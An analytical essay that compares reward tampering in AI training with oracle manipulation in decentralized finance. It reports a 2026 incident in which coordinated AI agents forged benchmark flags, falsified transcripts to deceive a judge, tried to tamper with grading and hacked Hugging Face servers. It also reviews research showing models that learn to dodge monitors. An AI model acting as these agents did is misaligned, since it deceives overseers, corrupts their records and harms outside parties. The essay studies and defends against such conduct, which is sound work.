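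In the published version of the benchmark, a correct flag counts only if a second AI agent, the judge, reads the full transcript and decides that the attack used the intended flaw. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted, because it had broken in another way in the remaining 90 cases. Wang and colleagues compared two judge models with human reviewers on 58 attempts. One agreed with the reviewers every time and the other 56 times.

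The benchmark measures the same fact in two ways. The published score is *F* × *J*, where *F* is 1 if the flag is correct and *J* is 1 if the judge accepts the transcript. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's version left out the judge, so its score was *F*.

The agents had good reason to expect a judge. They had read the ExploitGym paper, and according to their instructions, they would fail if they used anything but the intended flaw.

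### Impossible tasks

Some of the tasks had no honest solution. Wang and colleagues did not have a working attack for every flaw, and acknowledged that some flaws might be impossible to exploit. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the tasks, or 22 percent. Wijk and colleagues estimate that 30 to 40 percent cannot be solved through the intended flaw. Both figures may be right, because a model can sometimes reach the correct answer to such a task by exploiting a different flaw.

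The 22 percent of tasks that no model had solved made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board they later set up. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Part of this difference could be due to time spent working, since OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked, and an agent with an impossible task has no reason to finish early.

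The same thing had happened on a small scale in training. In May, OpenAI gave one agent a spreadsheet task that depended on web links it could not open, and the agent tried to break out to the internet. Another agent's task depended on a missing file, and it left a note asking other agents for the file. Training also rewarded some cheating. One agent was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing it, but it obtained the original, submitted a copy and received the reward.

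The agents gained nothing by admitting failure. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, the computer scientist Brad Knox and two coauthors found that an agent got the same failing mark whether it admitted failure or was caught cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) has a section headed "Difficult tasks without a safe exit". Letting agents report a task as impossible would be one such exit.

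### From a message board to an attack

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. They shared a server for installing software, and on 8 July some of them began leaving messages there for one another. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours of finding one another, the agents worked out how the benchmark generated its flags. One agent broke into its target, captured the flag, and confirmed that it matched the predicted value. From then on, an agent could produce the flag for any task without attacking anything.

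The agents expected the judge to look for where the flag first appeared in a transcript, so they did not simply submit these flags. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned" and warned newcomers not to look at theirs.

These warnings are better evidence of what the agents expected than their written reasoning alone, which can be unreliable. An agent has reason to avoid seeing a correct answer only if it expects someone to check how it got that answer.

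One agent with a large budget took over much of the coordination and assigned others to three lines of work. The table shows how far each line of work had got by 13 July and which part of a price feed it resembles.

| Target of the tampering | Could it hide an earlier look at the flag? | Result by 13 July | Nearest part of a price feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program under attack, by substituting an easier one | No | Agents built easier versions but never saw the benchmark use one | Source |
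| Transcripts and logs | Only by changing past entries | Small tests falsified new entries; no known change to past ones | Message |
| The grading process | Yes | Agents learned a little about how the scorer started | Formula |

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. The agents were looking for records of earlier ExploitGym runs there, or other clues to how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Hundreds joined in the next day, and about 700 took part in all. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They found nothing that helped them fool a scorer. Most stopped running early on 12 July, though the investigators could not establish why, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents a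 week later.

### How much of the record was false

Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts and found falsified entries in at least 96, or roughly 7 percent. Each of these entries recorded a result that the command would not have produced. Every case they found was a small test and easy to spot. At least 20 percent of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts.

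The agents made no comparable effort to disguise their written reasoning, although a judge with the full transcript could have read their plans there. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why, but they suggest that the models may have learned that graders ignore this reasoning, because OpenAI tries not to train on it.

The best evidence about the tampering comes from a part of the record that the agents left alone. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning, internal activity and tool use. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, when OpenAI replayed the incident, the new system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the breach. The replayed agents did not know about the system and could not adapt to it, so the test has the same weakness as the advance tests of REALab's tampering detector.

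The investigators could not rule out subtler falsification, since successful tampering might leave no trace in a transcript. Their other evidence has limits too:

- OpenAI set the dates, agreed the seven questions with the researchers, and could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers spent six days at its offices.
- Their data covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July. They did not carefully examine what the agents finally submitted.
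- Agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems between 13 and 19 July, outside the period under study, and may have gained new ways to edit records.
- The volume of text forced the researchers to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, and that model had supplied about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. An unreleased research model supplied nearly all the others.

Because of the last of these limits, the investigators depended on an unreliable tool to establish the facts. They noticed no deliberate lies in GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis, but Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) emphasizes that they were not confident they would have detected one. They did notice that the model often adopted the reasoning of the agents it was supposed to examine, which is why Wijk calls its analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept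 on a short leash*.

### Where the two reports differ

OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand the scorer. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It identified an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. When limited to one main motive per agent, it selected understanding the scorer for about 60 and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30.

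Those counts are rough, and the two motives overlap, because another agent's transcript might reveal both a solution and how it was scored. The order of events supports Wijk and colleagues more strongly than the counts do. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports their statement that the agents could already generate the flag for any task when the attack began. The agents still lacked a way to make the flag look honestly earned.

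The reports also differ on whether the tampering reached the official record. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be true if the graders and monitors use a separate record, but then investigators should work from that record as well.

OpenAI's report refers only to "agents" without giving a number, but the company confirmed that there were 700, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in 700-strong swarm, tried to cover tracks*.

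### Two causal diagrams

Let *A* be what an agent does, *S* whether it exploits the intended flaw, *F* the flag it submits, *T* the transcript and *R* the score. Θᵀ is the relation between what the agent did and what the transcript shows. As the agents saw it, the score depended on three paths:

- *A* → *F* → *R* (submit a correct flag)
- *A* → *S* → *T* → *R* (exploit the intended flaw, so that the transcript shows it)
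- *A* → Θᵀ → *T* → *R* (make the transcript show it anyway)

When a task is impossible, no action can change *S*, so the second path is unavailable. An agent that wanted both readings to come out right could only take the third path, which has the same form as taping fake diamonds to the lens.

OpenAI's actual setup had no arrow from *T* to *R*. Only the first path existed, and the agents already knew how to exploit it by producing a flag without breaking in. This is input tampering, because the flag was supposed to show that the agent had broken in. By the end of the first night, the agents had finished the only tampering that could have worked. Their days of work on transcripts could not affect *R*.

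By the path rule, the agents had no instrumental goal to alter their transcripts, since doing so could not raise their observed reward. They tried anyway because they acted on the first diagram. A designer can use the real diagram to work out which kinds of tampering would raise the observed reward, but to predict what an agent will attempt, the designer also needs the diagram the agent believes in.

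A short calculation shows how much depends on the belief. Suppose an agent has the correct flag and thinks that a judge exists with probability *p*. If it submits at once, it expects to pass with probability 1 − *p*. Suppose instead that it first falsifies its transcript, which has a chance *c* of wrecking its own run and, if the run survives, a chance *q* of fooling the judge. It then expects to pass with probability (1 − *c*)(1 − *p* + *pq*). Tampering looks better once

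*p* > *c*/(*c* + *q* − *cq*).

If *c* and *q* are both 20 percent, the threshold is about 56 percent. With no judge, *p* should have been 0, and tampering could only have lowered the chance of passing. Some agents apparently did crash their own runs while experimenting. One agent weighed such odds explicitly and abandoned a plan to interfere with the scoring, after estimating that the plan would help in less than 5 percent of cases and might spoil its submission in more than 20 percent.

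The mistake lasted because the agents could not easily test it. Each could submit only once and stopped running afterwards. Some arranged for a signal to reach the board when the scorer ran, but the most informative signal that Wijk and colleagues describe revealed only the beginning of a command. The Ostium attacker, by contrast, could try a false price with 100 USDC and see the profit before risking more.

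### Comparison with price feeds

The agents could delete log files in their own workspaces, but many of them recognized that a scorer would probably use another copy. They could not reach that copy to change old entries, but they could falsify new ones by interfering with the system that reported the results of their commands to it. Similarly, someone who forges price messages can get false entries added to a blockchain but cannot change existing ones.

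The flag and the judge in *F* × *J* resemble bZx's two prices, because in both cases the less favorable reading determines the result. Such a rule fails if the attacker controls both readings, as the bZx attacker did. The agents controlled the flag within hours but still had no proven way past a judge five days later, which suggests that the judge's reading would have been harder to fake.

Leaving out a check on how the agent obtained the flag made the score much easier to inflate. If OpenAI had checked only the flag, it would have credited an agent with an attack that the agent had never carried out. *CyberBinGym* (2026), a later benchmark, includes such a check and also isolates the test environment. A judge still depends on the transcript, though, and Wang and colleagues measured high accuracy on an ordinary sample of successful attempts, not on attempts by agents working together to deceive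 the judge.

The agents differ most from people who attack price feeds in how they coordinated. An attacker has reason to keep a method secret, because whoever uses it first may empty the pool. One agent's passing score didn't lower another's, so agents shared what they found, often with no benefit to their own task. Those that considered themselves poisoned thought they had little to lose, and some volunteered for experiments likely to end their runs. A flash loan similarly lets a single attacker fail without losing much.

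The message board also had no equivalent of arbitrageurs, because no agent stood to gain by exposing the others. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

Any agent could post on the message board under another's name, an authentication problem like that of a price feed. After a case of mistaken identity on 13 July, at least 19 agents published keys and began signing their messages. They sent 429 signed messages that day, and at least one agent appears to have acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature.

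## Price-feed defences that have a counterpart in reward design

Signing messages, as some agents in the July incident began to do, is an established defence for price feeds. Designers in decentralized finance also average prices over time, combine several sources, delay new prices, cap loans, and pause a platform when a price looks wrong. All six defences have a counterpart in reward design, though some fit much better than others.

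In *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi (2026) propose treating a price feed as safe when distorting the price would cost an attacker far more than the distortion could earn. Averages, medians and signatures raise the cost, while caps reduce the potential earnings. An agent in training spends no money, so the equivalent of the attacker's cost is the reward the agent gives up by tampering instead of working.

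### Averaging over time

Uniswap's second version keeps a running total of its price, weighted by how long each price lasted. If the total is *C*₀ at time *t*₀ and *C*₁ at time *t*₁, a contract can compute

average price = (*C*₁ − *C*₀) / (*t*₁ − *t*₀).

A time-weighted average price, or TWAP, weights each price by how long it lasts. A distortion that begins and ends within one transaction doesn't affect the average, because the blockchain's clock doesn't advance during a transaction. The attacker has to leave the false price in place until the next block, which rules out a flash loan and gives arbitrageurs a chance to sell into the pool. Werner and colleagues note that an attack that could fail at no cost then becomes one with upfront costs and a real risk of loss.

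Suppose the window covers ten blocks and the fair price is 1. An attacker who falsifies the price in a single block needs a price *r* such that (9 + *r*)/10 = 1.5 to raise the average by 50 percent, so *r* = 6. The formula from the bZx attack shows that a sixfold rise requires a purchase of √6 − 1, or about 1.45, times the pool's reserve. Raising the current price by 50 percent requires a purchase of only about 0.22 times the reserve.

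In a pool with reserve *y*, the attacker pays *y*(√*r* − 1) and receives tokens worth *y*(1 − 1/√*r*) at the fair price. Müller and colleagues define the cost of manipulation as the difference:

loss = *y*(√*r* + 1/√*r* − 2).

For a sixfold rise this is 0.86*y*, about 21 times the loss from a 50 percent rise.

An attacker can lose less by keeping the price 50 percent too high for all ten blocks. This costs 0.041*y* per block, or 0.41*y* in total, even if arbitrageurs restore the fair price after every block. The total is less than half the loss from one large spike, though everyone else has more time to react. This estimate assumes that arbitrageurs trade before the attacker can reverse the purchase. *ACon²* (2022) mentions that attackers can reduce the cost by colluding with miners, who decided the order of transactions on many blockchains. An attacker who is sure of the first trade in the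 next block could reverse the purchase and lose little more than the fees.

The designer has to choose the length of the window. *ACon²* attributes an attack on the lender Inverse Finance to a short window. According to Werner and colleagues, the attacker raised a token's price and borrowed against the token one block later.

Averaging over a long window leaves the contract with stale prices. Suppose a token falls from $100 to $60 and stays there. One block later, the ten-block average is still $96, so a contract that lends 75 percent of the collateral's value will lend $72 against a token that costs $60. Anyone can profit, without manipulating the price, by buying tokens, borrowing against them and not repaying the loan, until the average reaches $80 five blocks after the fall.

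A median over time reduces this problem. *Ormer* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) estimates the median of recent prices and combines windows of different lengths. On 4.13 million prices from real pools, its error was 15.3 percent smaller than a TWAP's and its delay was 49.3 percent shorter. A median over ten blocks also ignores a single false block, however extreme its price.

The counterpart in reward design is to compute the reward from a history of observations instead of the latest one. Simple averaging protects a reward less than it protects a lender, because a lender pays out on one reading, while training usually adds up the rewards from every step. If a trick raises one reading by 50, averaging over ten steps turns this into ten increases of 5, which still add up to 50. Averaging can help when the designer uses the result only once, for example to decide whether a whole episode counts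 as a success. A median would remove the jump, but it would also remove rare rewards that the agent had earned, such as the large apple in REALab.

Both methods work only against temporary distortions. In REALab, a median would filter out a push on the offset block but not a displaced base block. Arbitrageurs earn money by correcting a market price, but nobody in the tomato garden has a similar incentive to take the bucket off the agent's head. The main evidence for rewards based on histories is still Everitt and colleagues' proof that a suitable function exists, and that function requires knowing the correct sequence of actions in advance.

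### The median of several sources

A feed can also collect prices from several reporters and use the median. If one reporter out of 21 submits a price of a trillion dollars, the average is useless but the median barely changes. An attacker would have to control 11 reporters to set the median at will.

The comparison is closer when the sources are pools and the attacker has to pay to move each one. For 21 equal pools, with losses measured in units of one pool's reserve, Müller and colleagues' formula puts the attacker's loss from a 10 percent rise at about 0.048 for the average price and about 0.025 for the median, so the average is safer against small distortions. The median is safer against a tenfold rise. The attacker can raise the average that far by multiplying the price in a single pool by 190, at a loss of about 12, while raising the median requires a tenfold rise in 11 pools, at a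 loss of about 16.

Concentrating on one pool is worthwhile for an attacker because each further increase in its price becomes cheaper once the price has tripled. If arbitrageurs can trade freely between the pools, all 21 prices move together. A tenfold rise then costs about 31 whichever rule the feed uses, so the total amount of money in the pools matters more than the method of combining their prices.

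The wrongful liquidations of 2020, which involved $89 million of collateral, show the danger of relying on one source. Werner and colleagues report that Dai traded at $1.30 on the exchange Coinbase Pro for about 20 minutes. The lender Compound used a feed based partly on Coinbase's prices, and the price in that feed reached $1.23. Additional sources would have helped Compound, but they did little to protect Mango Markets, because Eisenberg bought on all three exchanges in its feed.

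Some feeds also discard any quote that is far from the others. *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Concerns in Solana Smart Contracts* (2025) warns that this can hide a real price change, leaving the contract with an old price when the market is moving fast.

A reward function can likewise use several sensors, or an ensemble of reward models, which are separate programs trained on human judgments to score behavior. The designer might use the median score or, more cautiously, the lowest. This works well against independent faults. If each of three sensors is wrong 10 percent of the time, at least two are wrong at once only 2.8 percent of the time. But if fog misleads all three sensors 5 percent of the time, adding more sensors like them cannot bring the error rate below 5 percent.

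Training makes shared faults more serious because it can lead an agent to repeat an action that fools two of the three sensors. Reward models that learn from the same judgments also share the mistakes in those judgments. The robot that put its hand between the camera and an object fooled the people judging it, so every model fitted to their choices would tend to reward the same trick. Adding a second camera at a different angle would help more than fitting ten more models to those choices.

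*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), now mainly of historical interest, concerns the extreme case in which an AI system falsifies several measurements at once. Agreement between the measurements then doesn't prove that the system succeeded, so a detector has to find some other difference between real and faked success. The paper left training an agent and measuring its success directly for later work. It also encouraged research on techniques that use a model's internal activity, which is a different kind of evidence from the measurements.

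The July 2026 incident is better evidence for combining different kinds of sources, because the agents could produce a correct flag much more easily than a convincing transcript.

Extra sensors and models cost money and take computing time. Using the lowest score in an ensemble can also slow learning, because a good but unusual solution earns little reward until every model scores it highly.

### Delays and approval in advance

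Maker, the lending system that issues Dai, waits an hour before using a new price. During that hour, anyone can see the pending price, and the people responsible for the system can block it if it is wrong. The delay also prevents a borrower from distorting a price and using it in the same transaction.

A delay by itself only postpones the damage, because a false price still takes effect if nobody blocks it. Werner and colleagues argue more generally that separating the steps of an attack in time does not remove the incentive to manipulate a market. The delay also makes every price an hour old. If a token falls from $100 to $60, a lender that lends 75 percent of a token's price will still offer $75 against it for up to an hour unless somebody intervenes.

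The equivalent in reward design is to judge an action before it can affect the judge. In *MONA*, an overseer scores each action for approval without waiting to see what the agent later gains from it. Decoupled approval, tested in REALab, is another way to protect the judgment from tampering.

The clearest test is Camera Dropbox, a 4×4 gridworld with an agent, two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera looks along the bottom row and ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole. The designer wants the agent to push in one box. The agent receives +1 for each box it pushes in and −0.01 for each step, and has at most 50 steps.

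If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can get both boxes into the hole. A run of *n* steps without blocking the camera gets a total reward of 1 − 0.01*n*, while a run of *m* steps that blocks it gets 2 − 0.01*m*. Blocking the camera therefore gives a higher reward unless it takes at least 100 more steps, which the 50-step limit makes impossible.

An agent that planned one step at a time and received the overseer's approval did not block the camera, while agents with long planning horizons did. The researchers also trained neural networks on the task, averaging over ten trials for each method. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the data they released:

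| Training method | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

In a further test, MONA also retrained an agent that had started out blocking the camera every time.

These agents had a nearly ideal overseer, whose approval was computed from a policy that already performed the task correctly. With random errors added to the approval, the agents had to plan further ahead to succeed, but there was still a planning horizon at which they did the task well without blocking the camera.

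A short-sighted agent can do better than the expert its approval is based on. Suppose the approval equals the total reward the expert would earn from the next state onwards. The agent then chooses the best single action to take before the expert takes over, which is at least as good as letting the expert act from the start. *MONA* proves that an agent that does this at every step earns at least as much as the expert on average.

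A second experiment resembles a lender that lets borrowers supply their own price feed. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then earned reward for writing code that passed them. It also earned reward for writing correct tests, but not for covering the problem well. With ordinary training, the model learned to write the same easy test ten times. Asked to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Over ten runs of each method, models trained with MONA earned less observed reward but did better on hidden tests.

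Maker's price delay gives people time to learn more before the price counts, whereas MONA excludes what happens later because the agent may have influenced it. The agent therefore can't learn a good plan if the overseer fails to appreciate it in advance. *MONA* gives the example of AlphaGo's Move 37, which looked like a blunder to expert Go players. In 2025, the paper did not recommend the method for the systems of the time.

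It is unclear how well MONA works with a realistic overseer. Heath replaced the ideal approval with simple classifiers trained on examples of the agent's behavior. The best run had no camera-blocking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that can do little has few opportunities to tamper, so the result doesn't show that this overseer was safe.

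### Caps, bounded rewards and quantilization

A lender can cap the total amount it lends against one asset, so that it can't lose more than the cap, whatever the price reading. Bonzo Lend paid out about $9 million against a few dollars' worth of SAUCE, and a cap of $100,000 would have limited the loss to that amount.

The formula for the cost of manipulation suggests how high a cap can safely be. Suppose a lender uses the ten-block average price from one pool and lends 75 percent of the collateral's value. An attacker multiplies the price by *R* for ten blocks and borrows the full *M*, using tokens that are really worth *M*/(0.75*R*). The profit is

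*M*(1 − 1/(0.75*R*)) − 10*y*(√*R* + 1/√*R* − 2).

If arbitrageurs restore the price after every block, no value of *R* makes this positive while *M* is below about 3.3 times the pool's reserve *y*. Above that limit, some distortions become profitable. A cap at this level turns away honest borrowers once others have used it up, and it is lowest for thinly traded tokens.

A bounded reward similarly limits what an agent can receive. In Camera Dropbox, capping the total reward for boxes at 1 would remove the advantage of blocking the camera, because a second box would add nothing and each extra step would reduce the reward by 0.01. This works because the designer knows how much reward the intended behaviour should earn, so the cap amounts to correcting the reward rule.

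A looser limit may achieve little. A cap of 10 points per step in REALab would allow for the large apple, but an agent that had moved the base block far enough could collect 10 points at every step. Ring and Orseau's agent chose the delusion box even though its rewards were limited to between 0 and 1. Bounds help most when an agent can already earn close to the maximum without tampering.

The match with lending is loose because a lender's payout is itself the loss, so capping the payout caps the harm. A reward is only a number, so if a robot vacuum has covered its dirt sensor, the floor stays equally dirty whether the robot receives a reward of 1 or 1,000.

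Quantilization limits the agent's behavior more directly. *MONA*, which credits the idea to a 2015 paper by Taylor, describes it as aiming to do fairly well rather than to get the highest possible return. In its standard form, the designer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those people usually take. The agent ranks these actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to how common each action is in the base distribution.

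If the base probability of an action is *b*, the agent takes it with probability at most *b*/*q*. If people tamper with a sensor once in 10,000 decisions and *q* is 1 percent, the agent tampers at most once in 100 decisions, even if tampering earns the highest reward, whereas an agent that maximized reward would then tamper every time.

This guarantee is derived mathematically, not from experiments, and it weakens over repeated decisions. A 1 percent chance of tampering per decision becomes a 63 percent chance of at least one instance in 100 independent decisions. A smaller *q* improves performance but reduces protection. *MONA* notes that the fraction and the distribution are difficult to choose. A designer who doesn't know how often the base distribution includes tampering can't calculate the risk.

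### Automatic pauses and training against monitors

A circuit breaker stops a contract from acting on a suspicious price. *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (Xiong, Liu and Li, 2026) combines a time-weighted average price (TWAP) with a breaker that suspends the feed when the current price differs from the average by more than 10 percent. In a simulated pool of 100 ETH and 200,000 USDC, selling 50 ETH pushed the price of ETH from $2,000 to $888.89, a fall of 55.56 percent. The average stayed within 5 percent of the fair price, and the breaker suspended the feed.

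The simulation covers a single attack by someone who doesn't try to avoid the defence. An attacker might even trigger the breaker on purpose to shut down a competitor's platform. By the formula above, raising the price by 10 percent in a pool with a reserve of $1 million costs only about $2,300. *ACon²* raises a similar concern about alarms that depend on the spread between several prices. Real crashes also trigger breakers, and a lender that pauses during a crash can't liquidate loans while the collateral still covers them.

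In reward design, a monitor looks for tampering and either penalizes the agent or stops the run. The 2020 detector in REALab failed once the agent trained against it, and experiments in 2026 show the same problem in language models. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a number puzzle. The model has to combine several integers, using each one once, into an expression that equals a target. It returns a solution and a function that tests it, and earns full reward if the solution passes its own test.

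The model can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the check that it used each integer only once, or substituting an easier puzzle. The researchers' monitor detected every test that always passed but neither of the other cheats. Before reinforcement learning, the model cheated in 4.7 percent of its attempts.

Without a monitor, the model learned to submit tests that always passed, and it did so in most of its attempts. When the researchers penalized this, the model stopped doing it completely but removed the check on the integers in about 26 percent of attempts. Larger and smaller penalties had much the same effect. Anyone relying on the monitor would have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

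The pattern also appeared in six simpler tasks with a much smaller model. In one, the model answered questions about the colors of objects and earned extra reward for using "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor missed only "indeed", and the penalized model learned to use that word consistently. Across the six tasks, whether flagged attempts were penalized or left out of training, almost all the remaining cheating was undetected. Stopping a run and discarding its data therefore does not solve the problem, because undetected cheats still earn reward and become more common.

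Ward and colleagues chose tasks and monitors that would produce this outcome, so the results don't show how often it happens in ordinary training. Their monitors also followed simple rules with fixed blind spots, and language-model monitors might give different results.

Their proposed alternative uses the monitor without changing the reward. They add two sets of neurons to the model. Attempts that the monitor flags update only the first set, and other attempts update both. After training, they delete the first set. On the number puzzle, the model cheated in up to 38 percent of attempts before the deletion and almost never afterwards. On a version of the puzzle where cheating was impossible, its solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than the original model's.

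The cheats the monitor missed did not become more common in this experiment. The researchers suggest that the model had little to gain from finding them, because the detected cheat still earned full reward during training. The method can fail when undetected cheats have little in common with detected ones. It also often produces a less capable model than a penalty does, because deleting neurons may remove some useful skills.

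No DeFi defence deletes part of what an attacker has learned, because a lender can't do that to a trader. A circuit breaker is also simpler to get right than a training monitor, because it only has to detect a bad price before the money leaves, whereas a training monitor also influences which kinds of cheating the agent learns.

### Signed feeds and isolated graders

A digital signature protects a price on its way to the contract, and isolation protects the program that computes the price. Xiong and colleagues propose running that program in an enclave, a protected area of a processor that the rest of the computer cannot read or change. The enclave holds the signing key and produces a cryptographic proof that the correct program is running. The contract checks this proof before accepting the price. Their simulation tested only the TWAP and the circuit breaker, not the enclave.

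These measures fail if the checks fail, as the attack on Bonzo Lend showed. They also don't make the source accurate. Werner and colleagues point out that a central provider with an enclave is still a single point of failure, because the provider may have an incentive to manipulate the data before it enters the enclave.

The counterpart is a grader that runs outside the agent's sandbox, the restricted environment where the agent works. The agent can submit an answer but can't edit the tests, the stored results or the program that calculates the reward. This is the closest match of the six because both fields use the same computer security methods for the same purpose. Isolating the grader also removes the opportunity to tamper with it, so this defence doesn't depend on detecting attempts or making tampering less rewarding.

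The number puzzle shows how a designer benefits from a test the model cannot change. During training, the model supplied its own test, and the reward depended only on that test. Ward and colleagues also ran a fixed test to measure honest performance. A trivial replacement test or a missing check on the integers would inflate the reward but not the fixed test's result. In REALab, the secure agent, whose reward bypassed the blocks, did far better than the standard agent.

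Isolation is difficult in practice because someone has to write and maintain tests outside the agent's control, and the agent may need broad permissions to do its job. A programming agent, for example, often has legitimate reasons to edit tests, so the designer must keep a separate set for grading. The tests can still be badly written, and isolation doesn't prevent tampering at the source.

### The six defences compared

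| Defence of a price feed | Counterpart in reward design | Main evidence for the counterpart | Where the match is loose | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over time | Reward computed from a history | A proof that a suitable function exists under certain conditions | Training adds up rewards, so an average may not change the total | Stale prices; rare rewards lost if the designer uses a median |
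| Median of several sources | Several sensors or reward models | Probability theory for independent faults; the flag and the judge in July 2026 | Reward models trained on the same judgments share mistakes | More equipment and computing; slower learning of unusual solutions |
| Delayed prices | Approval before an action takes effect | Camera-blocking fell from 91.5% to 0.0% with an ideal overseer | A delay lets in later information, while MONA excludes it | Stale prices; good plans that the overseer doesn't foresee |
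| Caps on borrowing | Bounded rewards and quantilization | Mathematical bounds | A cap limits a lender's loss but not the harm from an undone task | Honest borrowers turned away; weaker performance |
| Anomaly detection and pauses | Monitors and stopped runs | Penalties left undetected cheating in about 26% of attempts | Training favors whatever the monitor misses | False alarms; cheating that is harder to see |
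| Signed and isolated feeds | Graders outside the agent's sandbox | Secure rewards raised returns from 1.0 to 14.8 points in REALab | Very little; both leave the source exposed | Engineering work; fewer permissions for the agent |

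## Defences that do not carry over, and why

The six defences in the previous section change a price feed or the rule that uses it. Decentralized finance also depends on the people around a contract, who risk their own money, compete with one another and sometimes end up in court. Most of these pressures are missing when a designer trains an agent. But the designer has the advantage of deciding how the agent learns and plans, whereas a lender has no such control over borrowers.

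### Making corruption cost more than it earns

Some contracts depend on facts that have no market price, such as whether two governments have reached an agreement. UMA, a reporting system for blockchains, settles such questions by a vote among holders of its token. Its early documentation accepts that anyone can corrupt such a system at some price. It describes economic incentives as the only rule of law on blockchains, so UMA aims to make corruption cost more than it earns.

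Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, state this condition exactly for votes backed by stake, meaning money that voters deposit and can lose. Let *g* be the most an attacker could gain from a false result, *m* the share of the votes needed to decide it, and *W* the total stake behind the vote. The attacker must control stake worth *mW*. If a false vote forfeits all of that stake, the attack cannot make a profit as long as

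*W* ≥ *g*/*m*.

Suppose a false result would earn an attacker $650,000, and deciding the result takes 65 percent of the votes. The vote then needs $1 million of stake behind it, so that the attacker risks $650,000, as much as they would gain. With only $400,000 staked, the attacker would make a profit of $390,000 even after losing the $260,000 they put at risk.

The condition can fail if the same stake backs several votes. If the same $1 million backs two votes, an attacker who controls $650,000 could falsify both and collect $1.3 million. Liu and colleagues add a second condition that stops the system from counting the same dollar twice. The attacker must also lose the stake. If the chance of forfeiting it is only one-half, the vote needs $2 million. Their proof assumes that somebody always reports a corrupted result and that a trusted reviewer always judges it correctly.

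An agent in training brings no money to forfeit, but that matters less than it seems. Suppose the designer subtracts a deposit *D* from the agent's reward at the start and returns it at the end unless the agent has been caught tampering. If *r* is the reward for the task, and *c* is 1 for an agent that gets caught and 0 otherwise, the total is

*r* − *D* + *D*(1 − *c*) = *r* − *Dc*.

Losing a deposit of *D* is the same as a penalty of *D* for getting caught. A contract has to collect the deposit in advance because an anonymous user may vanish before paying a penalty, but a designer controls the agent's reward and can impose any penalty afterwards.

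The designer has no reliable way to set *c*. When Ward and colleagues penalized the cheats their monitor could detect, the model switched to one the monitor couldn't detect, and larger penalties changed little. Staking carries over better if the designer has a trustworthy check, even one that takes too many resources to run on every episode. If cheating adds 1 point and the designer audits 1 percent of episodes, a penalty of more than 100 points makes cheating lose points on average. Such rare, large penalties would make learning noisier, and any cheat the audit missed would still add points.

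After training, there may be no reward left to withhold. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests giving AI systems things they want that cost little, and withholding them from a system that developers notice acting dangerously. This would be closer to a forfeitable deposit, but developers would have to know what the system wanted and would still have to notice the dangerous behaviour.

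### The Polymarket vote of March 2025

Polymarket, a platform where people bet on events, uses UMA to settle disputed bets. A "yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. One market in March 2025 was on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with US President Donald Trump before April, and people had traded about $7 million on it. As Malwa (2025) reported in *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*, the probability of "yes" implied by the share price rose from 9 to 100 percent between 24 and 25 March, although the two countries had reached no official agreement. The market paid out on "yes". Polymarket admitted that the payout came too soon but refused refunds and stood by UMA's voting process.

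Under UMA's procedure, anyone can propose an answer or challenge one by depositing $750, and whoever turns out to be wrong loses the deposit. In the Ukraine market, this part worked because someone challenged the premature "yes", but the token holders' vote that followed failed.

UMA's *FAQs* explain that voters submit their votes in secret and reveal them a day later. An answer wins if it gets 65 percent of the staked tokens. Stakers who chose a different answer or didn't vote lose about 0.1 percent of their stake to those who chose the winning answer, so a dissenter with $1 million staked would lose about $1,000.

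These rules count whichever answer wins the vote as correct. A majority that votes for a false answer therefore keeps the stake that was meant to deter it and collects the penalties of those who voted for the true one.

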